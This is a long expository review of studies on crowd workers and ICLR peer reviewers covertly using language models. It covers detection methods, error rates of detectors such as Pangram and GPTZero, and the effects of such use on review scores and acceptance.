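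The experiment probably understates the effect of covert delegation in one respect. Its annotators had not asked for help and still had to read the excerpt, while someone who uses a chatbot to avoid the work is likely to copy more. But the experiment may also overstate the effect, because everyone in the assisted groups saw suggestions, and perhaps only a minority of an ordinary pool would look for them. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists, or members of the community in question, might resist suggestions more than crowd workers do.

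GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions accounts for some of the difference. Annotators felt more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions.

Many annotators now get model suggestions from their employer. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers about annotation and describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking a machine's labels. They conclude that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the mental effort to disagree. When an employer supplies the suggestions, a developer can at least have people label some items without them.

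### Whether model labels stand out from human ones

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can replace one person in a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. The researchers replaced one person's labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and recalculated the agreement. Then they restored the original labels and repeated this for the next person. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

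On film ratings from a group of 19 people, alpha was 0.199 both before and after the swap. Random ratings lowered it to 0.164. A statistical test confirmed that the model's effect was negligible, meaning smaller than a margin based on normal differences between groups of people (*p* = 0.004). A buyer who looked only at overall agreement would therefore not have noticed the model.

The other task was to judge whether political statements about COVID-19 were true. Here the test could not confirm that the effect was negligible (*p* = 0.155), but this does not show that the model stood out, since alpha barely moved, from 0.098 to 0.100. The group's 43 members hardly agreed with one another, and even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090. In such a group, this method is unlikely to detect one worker who submits a model's answers, however bad those answers are. GPT-4o mini did tend to avoid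 "true" and "false" and choose the middle of the scale, which might be noticeable across many answers from one worker.

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify individual workers who used language models to label data. One dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies, labelled by people recruited through Prolific. In this dataset, GPT-4's choices were more informative about a human labeller's choices than one expert's choices were about another's. The usual practice of trusting workers who agree with their peers could therefore reward those who copy GPT-4.

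Their solution has the buyer put the same questions to a chatbot and look for agreement between workers that the chatbot's answers don't explain. For example, suppose the chatbot prefers reply A in 100 comparisons, and a typical worker prefers B in 30 of them. A second worker who really reads the replies also chooses B 30 times, and 20 of these choices fall on the same comparisons. The two workers then agree on 80 of the 100. If the buyer instead matches the first worker's answer to one comparison with the second worker's answer to another, they agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The honest worker's score is the difference, 22 points. A worker who copies the chatbot always chooses A, so they agree with the typical worker 70% of the time whether the buyer matches answers to the same comparison or to different ones, and they score zero.

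Real datasets don't record who cheated, so the researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. In the preference data, the method ranked an honest worker above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for older methods and 50% for guessing.

The method is useful for judging a whole dataset but risky as grounds for punishing individual workers, since an honest worker would rank below a cheater about 15% of the time. The researchers had to treat all the original workers as honest, though some may have used a chatbot themselves. The method works best when the buyer's chatbot is the same one the cheaters use. It offers no guarantee against a worker who reads the replies, forms an opinion and blends it with the chatbot's answer. Many conscientious people may use chatbots this way.

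### Reports from the labelling industry

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from specialised firms. Scale AI, one of the largest, runs a platform called Outlier. According to Nieman Lab, Outlier pays remote workers by the hour to label data, write test prompts and grade chatbot answers, and Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

The most specific report of covert delegation concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Futurism relays an investigation by the magazine *Inc.*, which obtained internal documents about the "Bulba Experts" programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors who were supposed to be experts flooded the programme with material labelled spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Scale AI often paid them anyway. Futurism does not report what share of the spam came from chatbots.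 The thought processes were written text, which a reviewer can recognise as generated. A reviewer would have had much less to notice if the same people had let a chatbot choose between two replies.

Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (June 2023) reported that many contractors who labelled data through Mechanical Turk had already begun to use AI for it. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where workers exchange advice, including how to use existing models to do the work. These reports suggest that the practice is not rare, but they don't show whether it affects 5% of labels or 50%.

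Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, reports that the firms use software to track contractors' hours to stop them from using AI to critique AI. Hourly pay also removes the reward for finishing sooner, though a worker who delegates still saves effort. Tracking hours cannot establish whether a worker spent the time thinking or using a chatbot on another device.

### The workers' position

The work can be intricate and poorly paid. Fortune reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza signed up to label images for Scale AI and received 43 pages of instructions, which told him to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armour. Workers in Kenya earned as little as a dollar an hour for this kind of task, a wage that gives people little reason to memorise such long instructions when a chatbot can apply them.

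AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that Outlier pays far less in poorer countries than in Europe and the United States, and that there is a black market in European accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, some of whom accused the firms of underpayment and wage theft. Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models, ended a large project for Meta and cut thousands of contractors, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Some of the contractors said they were then offered similar work at lower pay.

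Annotators in insecure work have a reason to give the answer they think the buyer wants. In the papers that Munir and colleagues reviewed, workers suppressed their own views to avoid losing money. Workers who do this could easily start asking a chatbot for the likely majority answer, and buyers who reject unusual labels encourage them to.

Firms also accuse the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays Business Insider's finding that anyone with the link could open certain Scale AI spreadsheets. Some marked named workers as "cheating", and others listed contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The reports don't show how many of these cases involved chatbots. But an annotator accused of delegating a label would struggle to prove that the judgment was their own, because a click leaves no drafts or notes.

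A buyer can protect the data without deciding whether an annotator cheated. When their page flagged someone for copying text during the main task, Aquilina and colleagues left the flagged labels out of the dataset but still paid the person for the posts they had completed.

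## Machine-written text in ICLR reviews of 2024 and 2025

Peer reviews give researchers much more text to examine than labels do, because a reviewer writes several paragraphs about each paper. ICLR is the easiest conference to study because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and anyone can compare reviews from before ChatGPT's release with later ones.

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9% of the text in 2023 reviews at four conferences. In a count for ICLR 2026, cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), over 21% of reviews were classed as wholly model-written. Later researchers reused the 2024 paper's method to study how models affect scores.

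### Estimating a share from word counts

Liang and colleagues made a population estimate, so they did not try to work out who had written each review.

They used 40,132 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022 as human text. For model text, they gave papers and the reviewing instructions to GPT-4 and collected its reviews. They then counted how many sentences in each collection contained each adjective. For any sentence *x* in a new review, they used these counts to calculate the probability of such a sentence in human writing, *P*(*x*), and in model writing, *Q*(*x*).

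If a share *a* of the new sentences came from a model, the probability of seeing sentence *x* is (1 − *a*)*P*(*x*) + *aQ*(*x*). The researchers multiplied these probabilities over all the new sentences and chose the value of *a* that maximized the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marker word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of model sentences and 2% of the sentences in new reviews. If *a* is the share of new sentences written by a model, the word's expected frequency in the new reviews is 1% × (1 − *a*) + 11% × *a*, which equals 2% when *a* is 10%. Maximising the product gives the same answer. If 20 of 1,000 new sentences contain the word, the product is (0.01 + 0.10*a*)^20 × (0.99 − 0.10*a*)^980. It is about 50 times as large at *a* = 10% as at 0%, and about seven times as large as at 20%.

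People would have written about nine of those 20 sentences and the model about eleven. Another 89 model sentences would not contain the word. The word is therefore poor evidence against any single reviewer, though it gives a usable estimate for the whole collection.

The real calculation uses all adjectives except technical terms. For each sentence, it multiplies the probabilities of the adjectives present by the probabilities that the others are absent, as if adjectives occurred independently. They don't, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some error. But some adjectives became much more common in the ICLR 2024 reviews, where "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, "intricate" 11 times and "commendable" 10 times.

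A more serious weakness is that people's own vocabulary can change. If reviewers began to use the marker word in 1.5% of their sentences, the formula would give an estimate of 5% model text for reviews that contained none. Such changes seem to have been small before ChatGPT, since the estimates for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, stayed between 1.4 and 1.9% from 2019 to 2022. Those estimates don't rule out a change in 2023, when many researchers were reading a lot of ChatGPT's prose.

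### How much model text the reviews contained

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with generated ones in known proportions. For ICLR 2023 reviews, the method estimated the generated share at 1.6% when it was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. The largest error across the three conferences was 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers generated the test reviews with a different prompt, the largest error rose to 3.9 points. They also tried detectors that classify text piece by piece, and the best of these was off by up to 11.2 points on conferences it had not been trained on.

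The table shows the results for the four conferences, including CoRL (robot learning) and EMNLP (language processing). The main estimates are based on adjectives, and the last two columns give estimates based on adverbs or verbs instead.

| Conference | Year before, adjectives | Adjectives | Adverbs | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
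| ICLR 2024 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | No data | 16.9% | 11.7% | 20.6% |

The published 95% intervals for the adjective estimates are narrow, at most 0.7 points either side, because the sample has so many sentences. They leave out the much larger uncertainty about which words to count. EMNLP's share could be 12% or 21% depending on that choice. The 12% comes from counting adverbs, which tended to underestimate high shares in the tests, so it is probably too low. No earlier EMNLP reviews were available, so nobody could check what share the method would estimate for reviews written there before ChatGPT.

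Liang and colleagues found no significant rise in machine-written text in reviews for 15 Nature journals, where the estimated share went from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. In ICLR 2024 reviews, the share varied widely by subject, with 20.9% for papers about datasets and benchmarks and 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning. Reviews on some subjects may be easier to delegate, but some subjects may also call for more of the adjectives that the method treats as signs of a model.

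Two further tests examined what kind of use the method detects. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When they reduced human reviews to short outlines and had a model expand them into full text, the method counted nearly all of the result as model text. The 2023 figures therefore probably exclude most light polishing but include reviews in which the reviewer formed an opinion and had a model write it up. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews.

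### Reviews from hurried or unsure reviewers

Liang and colleagues also estimated the share of model text for separate groups of reviews. The estimate was higher for reviews submitted three days or less before the deadline than for earlier ones. They call this a significant spike in the paper's summary, but describe the increase as "small but consistent" in the detailed discussion.

Reviewers who replied less to authors during the discussion period tended to have more model-written text in their reviews. So did reviewers who rated their own confidence at 1 or 2 out of 5. At ICLR, a 2 means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Model-written text also tended to be more common in reviews without the phrase "et al.", which the researchers used as a sign that a reviewer had cited other work.

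These findings fit the idea that people delegate when they lack time or expertise, but they do not show that using a model made reviewers less engaged. Someone who leaves a review until the last evening may cite little and ignore the authors' replies with or without a model. Liang and colleagues make the same point about citations, noting that they cannot know what these reviewers would have written without ChatGPT.

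Reviews that were more like the other reviews of the same paper had a higher estimated share of model text. For each paper, the researchers converted the reviews into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the review closest to the average with the one furthest from it. The similarity could reflect shared opinions or only a shared style, since two reviews that ChatGPT wrote will sound alike even if they criticise different things.

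*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by matching individual criticisms. At ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, two reviews of the same paper shared more of their criticisms if a detector had flagged both than if it had flagged neither. With one of the detectors, the difference was between 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points. The difference did not appear in ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT when the researchers flagged the 45% that looked most like model text. That makes shared style a less likely explanation, though the older reviews can't have resembled each other in quite the way real model text does.

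### Scores from model-assisted reviews

For an author, it matters most whether a reviewer's use of a model changes the paper's score. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) examined this using all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. A population estimate cannot classify individual reviews, so the study used the detector GPTZero.

GPTZero flagged 17.4% of the 2024 reviews, compared with roughly 1 to 2% in each year before ChatGPT. The researchers treated the earlier flags as false positives and subtracted that rate, estimating that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were model-assisted, meaning that a model had written some or all of the text. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for model-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. GPTZero flagged at least one review for 49.4% of the papers.

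This share of reviews is compatible with the 10.6% of sentences that Liang and colleagues found for the same conference. Both figures would be right if, for example, the model-assisted reviews were of normal length and about two thirds model text.

Russo Latona and colleagues compared scores for 3,357 ICLR 2024 papers that had at least one flagged review and two unflagged ones. Reviewers could give a paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and the threshold for acceptance was roughly between 5 and 6. Scores in the flagged reviews were 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When a flagged and an unflagged review of the same paper gave different scores, the flagged one was higher 53.4% of the time, a small but probably real difference.

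The gap was larger for papers that other reviewers disliked. When another human reviewer had given a paper the lowest score of 1, the scores in flagged reviews were 0.45 points higher than those in the remaining human reviews.

### Whether the extra points change decisions

A slightly higher score does not change the decision on a paper that the conference would clearly accept or reject. Russo Latona and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the effect on acceptance by pairing each paper that had exactly one flagged review with a similar paper that had none.

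Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and a flagged score of 8 might be paired with one with human scores of 5, 6 and 6. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in meaning. They found a match for 2,580 of 2,619 papers.

Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted (*p* = 0.024). For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points. Similar borderline papers with only human reviews had an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

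The borderline result is fragile for three reasons:

- The researchers divided the papers into seven groups by score, and only the borderline group showed a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.024). With seven unrelated tests and no real effect, at least one would reach the usual 5% level about 30% of the time. It does help that the researchers had good reason to expect the largest effect in this group.
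- The matches were close in scores but loose in subject. Only 19.6% of the pairs had a keyword in common, although this was far more than the 1.0% for random pairs.
- A very small hidden difference between the papers would be enough to undo the result. If the papers in a pair are truly comparable, each has a 50% chance of being the one with the flagged review. The researchers calculated that the result would stay significant only if hidden differences kept this chance between 48 and 52%.

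A larger difference is easy to imagine. For instance, a paper in a fashionable area may attract busy reviewers who use chatbots and also appeal more to the area chair. Neither the scores nor a loose match between abstracts would reveal this.

### From a share of text to a count of reviews

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied a larger collection of over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and 2025, and ICML 2025. They applied Liang and colleagues' formula to each review separately and called a review model-assisted if the estimated share of model text was above 15%.

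By this standard, the share of model-assisted reviews at ICLR rose from 15.5% in 2024 to 26.65% in 2025. At NeurIPS, it fell from 20.9% to 16.9% over the same period. At ICML 2025, which banned language models in reviewing, it was 18.8%. The NeurIPS and ICML figures are not directly comparable with ICLR's because they come almost entirely from reviews of accepted papers.

None of these percentages is a share of text. The threshold turns a quantity that varies from review to review into a yes or no, and the resulting count depends on how the model text is spread. In the following invented cases, a model wrote 10% of all the text in 100 reviews of equal length:

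| How the model text is spread | Share of all text | Reviews above the 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews are entirely model text | 10% | 10% |
| 50 reviews are one-fifth model text | 10% | 50% |
| All 100 reviews are one-tenth model text | 10% | 0% |

A reviewer who had a model write four of their 20 sentences therefore counts the same as one who delegated the whole review. It is fairer to compare the 26.65% with the 15.5%, because both come from the same method and conference, than with the 10.6% from Liang and colleagues, which can't be used to conclude that use more than doubled.

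Chance also matters more when the formula is applied to single reviews. If a 20-sentence review contains the marker word from the earlier example once, the word's frequency is 5% and the estimated model share is 40%. A person who uses the word in 1% of sentences would use it at least once in 18% of reviews of that length, and the formula would wrongly flag those reviews. It would also miss about 10% of wholly generated reviews, because the word would not appear in them. The real method does better because it combines many words, but a single review still contains little text.

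Sharma and colleagues also took their word frequencies from the abstracts of computer science papers and from model paraphrases of those abstracts. Words of praise and criticism are common in reviews but rare in abstracts, which could push the estimate for a human-written review up or down. The model text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss reviews written with Claude or Gemini. A fall like the one at NeurIPS could mean that fewer reviewers used models, or that more of them used models with a different vocabulary.

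### Whether model-assisted reviews favour model-assisted papers

Authors use language models too, and Sharma and colleagues cite experiments that found models tend to prefer model-written text. If reviewers passed on this preference, authors would gain by having a model write their papers. At first sight, the ICLR data seem to show this preference. Papers classed as human averaged 5.12 in human reviews and 5.37 in model-assisted ones, a gap of 0.25 points. Model-assisted papers averaged 4.15 and 4.78, a gap of 0.63.

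These averages compare different papers, so the researchers next compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind. Scores in model-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.24 points for human papers and 0.34 points for model-assisted ones. The apparent favour towards model-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 to about 0.10 points, with only weak evidence that it was more than chance (*p* = 0.058).

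The quality of the papers may explain the remaining difference. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its score as a rough measure of quality, and compared the other reviews. For papers with a quality score of 3 or less, model-assisted reviews gave about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human ones. For good papers there was hardly any difference. Model-assisted papers were also more common among weak papers, at 6.2% of those with a score of 3 or less and 2.2% of those with a score of 8 or more.

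Together, these two patterns can look like favouritism towards model-assisted papers. Suppose that model-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to any strong one, whoever wrote it. If 70% of model-assisted papers and 40% of human-written papers are weak, the average gain is 0.32 points for model-assisted papers and 0.18 for human-written ones. The gap arises only because more of the model-assisted papers are weak.

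When Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, the extra kindness to model-assisted papers was no longer statistically significant in any group. It was 0.04 points for the weakest papers, 0.08 for papers that scored 5, −0.09 for those that scored 6, and 0.37 for the strongest. But these groups contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 model-assisted papers, too few to detect a modest preference. Another analysis compared scores across papers instead of within each paper, and still found extra kindness of about half a point to model-assisted papers of medium quality.

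The evidence for general leniency towards weak papers is therefore stronger than the evidence against favouritism. Leniency has practical consequences even without favouritism. Human reviews matched the final decision 77.7% of the time, and model-assisted reviews 73.8%. When model-assisted reviews of papers with a quality score of 5 differed from the decision, they had nearly always recommended accepting a paper that ICLR rejected.

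### What a model does without a reviewer

A reviewer who uses a model may still ignore its assessment of the paper or never ask for one. To see what reviews a model would produce alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025 using the conference's guidelines.

Its ratings fell almost entirely between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper. It rated human papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 2.2 points higher. The difference between these two gaps again probably reflects the number of weak papers, since it disappeared in a separate sample of accepted papers. A reviewer who gives everything 6.5 rates a bad paper 3.5 points higher than a colleague who gives it 3, and a good paper 1.5 points lower than a colleague who gives it 8. More importantly, such a reviewer's ratings don't help the area chair judge which paper is better.

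Ratings from real model-assisted reviews were much less compressed, so most reviewers were evidently not just copying a chatbot's score. They may have lowered the model's rating, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to write up their own views. The confidence ratings also suggest some human input. GPT-4o almost always rated its confidence at 4 out of 5, whereas reviewers who submitted model-assisted reviews reported slightly less confidence than other reviewers of the same paper.

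The researchers used GPT-4o, which was already an older model, and avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. They also used only one basic prompt per conference. A newer model or a prompt asking for strictness might produce a wider range of scores.

Area chairs seem to use models even more than reviewers do. Of the recommendations they wrote for ICLR 2025, 49% were above the 15% threshold. This may be partly because much of the task is summarising other people's reviews. Among papers with the same average score and level of disagreement between reviewers, those with a model-assisted recommendation had about 24% higher odds of acceptance.

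But when Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide on 230 papers based on their reviews, it accepted only 19.1%, while the conference accepted 46.5%. If area chairs had adopted the model's decisions, model-assisted recommendations should have been harsher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use a model mainly for acceptances, which are easier to summarise, and write rejections themselves.

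### What could produce the score gap

Both papers found that model-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews of the same submission, by 0.14 points with one way of classifying reviews and 0.24 with another. The submission's quality therefore cannot explain the gap, but the reviewers are different people, and neither research team could control for that.

Suppose that some reviewers habitually give scores half a point higher than their colleagues do. If they make up 50% of those who use a model and 22% of those who don't, the two groups' average scores will differ by (50% − 22%) × 0.5, or 0.14 points, even if using a model has no effect on anyone's score. Reviewers who lack time or expertise could produce the same result. Someone who has not understood a paper may hesitate to give it a 1, whether or not they use a chatbot, and Liang and colleagues found more model-written text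 in reviews from people with low confidence.

The way researchers identify model text could also create part of the gap. Many of the adjectives that Liang and colleagues list as typical of models are words of praise, such as "commendable", "innovative" and "admirable". A reviewer who likes a paper will use more of them than one who dislikes it. Friendly human reviews, which also give higher scores, may therefore look more like model text than hostile ones. Researchers could test this by checking whether the most model-like reviews from before ChatGPT also gave higher scores.

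It is also quite possible that using a model causes reviewers to give higher scores. A reviewer who asks a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses gets a polite, balanced list, which may make a 3 feel too harsh. GPT-4o's compressed ratings fit this explanation, and so does the gap being largest for weak papers. But timid or hurried reviewers would show the same pattern.

Comparing the same reviewer's scores with and without a model would help, but outsiders can't do this because ICLR publishes reviews without names. A conference could also randomly choose which reviewers may use a model and compare the two groups' scores.

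The higher scores could account for nearly all of the average effect on acceptance. When a paper has four reviews, an extra 0.14 points from one of them raises the average by 0.035. In the statistical model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions, this would increase the odds of acceptance by about 12%. Russo Latona and colleagues found an increase of 13.8% across all their matched papers. It is still unknown whether the higher scores came from the models or from the people who chose to use them, so the source of the effect on acceptance is also unknown.

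## The ICLR 2026 count: one review in five classed as fully AI-generated

On 18 November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, announced that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Authors were still replying to the reviews at the time, whereas the studies of ICLR 2024 and 2025 came out after the conference had decided on the papers. Pangram's detector judges each review separately, and the company posted every result on a public website.

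### Complaints, a bounty and a scan

That month, authors had begun to share reviews on social media that they thought a chatbot had written. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several examples. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the chatbot had failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its opening remarks. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, one team withdrew its paper in protest because reviewers had faulted it for leaving out experiments that the team said were in the text.

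A pasted opening remark is hard to explain innocently, but a tired human reviewer can also overlook an experiment. Such anecdotes can't show how common the practice was. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that some reviews of his own paper were AI-generated. He publicly offered a bounty to anyone who would scan all the ICLR 2026 reviews, and Pangram accepted.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, gives the total number of reviews as 75,800. The fully generated reviews gave an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews. They were also longer than human reviews, while reviews that a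 model had only edited were about the same length.

Authors seem to have relied on models less than reviewers did. Pangram classed 61% of the submissions as mostly human-written, and 9% as more than half AI-written. Plagiarism Today suggests this is because researchers want to write their papers, whereas ICLR required them to review five papers in two weeks.

The higher scores don't establish that reviewers delegated their judgment as well as their wording, because the two averages come from different reviewers and different papers. Emi treats the scores as evidence of delegated judgment, reasoning that rewording alone should leave the average unchanged. When Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers, the gap was 0.14 points, and even that could reflect differences between reviewers who choose to use a model and those who don't. Some earlier informal analyses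 found AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones.

### How a detector grades a review

Zero-shot detectors, one of the two main kinds of AI-text detector, need no training on examples of machine writing. They use a language model to calculate how probable each word is, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so a text full of such words looks machine-written. The simplest version averages the logarithms of these probabilities. If the words of one text have a typical probability of 0.4 and those of another 0.2, the averages are about −0.9 and −1.6. The user picks a cut-off, such as −1.2, and the detector flags every text with a higher average.

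This method can flag people who write clear, conventional prose. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns that AI output shares many statistical patterns with professional writing because developers trained their models on it, as The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports.

Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human texts and machine-written counterparts. They are more accurate, but their results come without reasons that an accused reviewer could dispute. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has described its detector as essentially a black box.

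For the ICLR reviews, Pangram used a new classifier called EditLens, which estimates how much a model has changed a text. Its developers measured how much AI-edited texts differed from their human originals, then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone. It sorts texts into five grades: fully human, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited and fully AI-generated.

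Like the results of other detectors, these grades describe the wording of a review and don't show who made the judgment.

To test for errors, Pangram also ran EditLens on more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022. These reviews predate ChatGPT, so nearly every flag must be a mistake. EditLens marked 12 as edited to some degree and none as fully generated. Zero errors in 10,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The rate for new reviews could be somewhat higher if Pangram's training data included the old ones, which are public.

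The control is good evidence that EditLens rarely mistakes purely human writing for a chatbot's. But it doesn't measure how often EditLens mistakes a human review polished with AI for a generated one, because nobody was polishing reviews with ChatGPT in 2022.

### What errors would do to the count

The table shows how false positives would affect the 21%, using the same correction that Veselovsky and colleagues applied to crowd workers' summaries. It assumes that the detector missed no generated reviews and was equally likely to flag any of the others by mistake.

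| False-positive rate | Reviews wrongly classed as fully generated | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 21.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 20.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 605 | 20.2% |

These errors come from the roughly 60,000 reviews that were not fully generated, many of which a model had edited. Pangram classed fewer than 38,000 reviews as wholly human, and the two higher rates would produce at most 38 and 380 errors among them.

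Even the highest rate would barely change the overall share. But at that rate, if ICLR punished every reviewer the detector flagged, some 600 people could lose their own papers over reviews that a model had not generated.

### Polished and expanded reviews

The more serious objection is that a false-positive rate measured on purely human text may not apply to reviews that people wrote with some AI help. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dataset of 50,156 reviews. The dataset started with 3,499 human reviews from 2013 to 2017, and language models produced other versions of them with different amounts of human input.

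In the most extreme case, the model received only the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines. In another, it also received key points taken from a human review, which it expanded into a full review. For the polished versions, the model received a complete human review but not the paper, and was told to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content.

The table shows the percentage of each type of review that five detectors classed as AI-generated. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote or polished these reviews. For the two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, the figures leave out reviews they labelled "mixed".

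| Detector | Generated from paper and guidelines | Expanded from key points | Polished by a model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Pangram wrongly flagged about one polished review in 32, but the rate depended on which model did the polishing. It was 0.5% for GPT-5 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two reviewers who both followed the rule could therefore face very different risks of being accused.

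This error alone would not lower the 21% by much. Even if every ICLR review that wasn't fully generated had been polished, and Pangram had wrongly flagged 3.1% of them, the corrected share would be 18.4%.

But people may polish their reviews less carefully than Saha and colleagues did. When a reviewer also uploads the paper, doesn't tell the model to preserve the content, or sets a generous word limit, the model sometimes adds criticisms of its own. Pangram classed around 20% of such reviews as AI-generated.

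That could make a larger difference. Pangram put at least 22,000 ICLR reviews in its three edited grades. Suppose all of these were carelessly polished, and that they made up four fifths of such reviews, with the other fifth placed in the top grade. Then 5,500 of the 15,899 reviews in the top grade would be carelessly polished, and the share of truly generated reviews would fall to about 14%. This assumption is deliberately unfavourable, and the error rates may not transfer exactly, because Saha and colleagues used a version of the detector with three labels instead of five grades.

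Reviews that a model expanded from key points are harder to correct for, because Pangram classed nearly all of them as AI-generated and nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers worked this way. Saha and colleagues regard such reviews as mixed authorship and conclude that the 21% probably overstates the share of reviews that were fully generated. But the models turned an average of 163 words of key points into 679 words, so most of the text and much of the reasoning came from the model. Whether these reviews belong in the count depends on whether "fully AI-generated" refers to the prose or to the verdict.

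The count may also have missed some AI-generated reviews that were run through a "humanizer", a program that paraphrases machine text to evade detectors. When Saha and colleagues ran generated reviews through one, the share that Pangram classed as AI fell from 100% to 44.6%, and another 48.2% were classed as mixed. The three zero-shot detectors classed every paraphrased review as human.

The researchers also tried to improve detection by generating 45 reviews of each paper and measuring how similar a submitted review was to them. Classifiers based on these similarities wrongly flagged 4 to 8% of polished reviews and 2 to 4% of purely human ones, probably because people and models often notice the same obvious flaws.

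*SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector for mathematical scientific text had the same difficulty as Pangram on this dataset. The detector often classed polished reviews as AI. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged none of them, it missed most generated reviews.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids AI generation. A total ban would avoid punishing reviewers for permitted polishing, but it would still be hard to enforce because Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human.

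### Tests by outsiders

Pangram sells AI detectors, so it has a commercial interest in these results, which is a good reason to look for tests by people who don't sell them. The announcement of the ICLR count ends with a call for conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the newsletter platform Substack has since become a Pangram partner.

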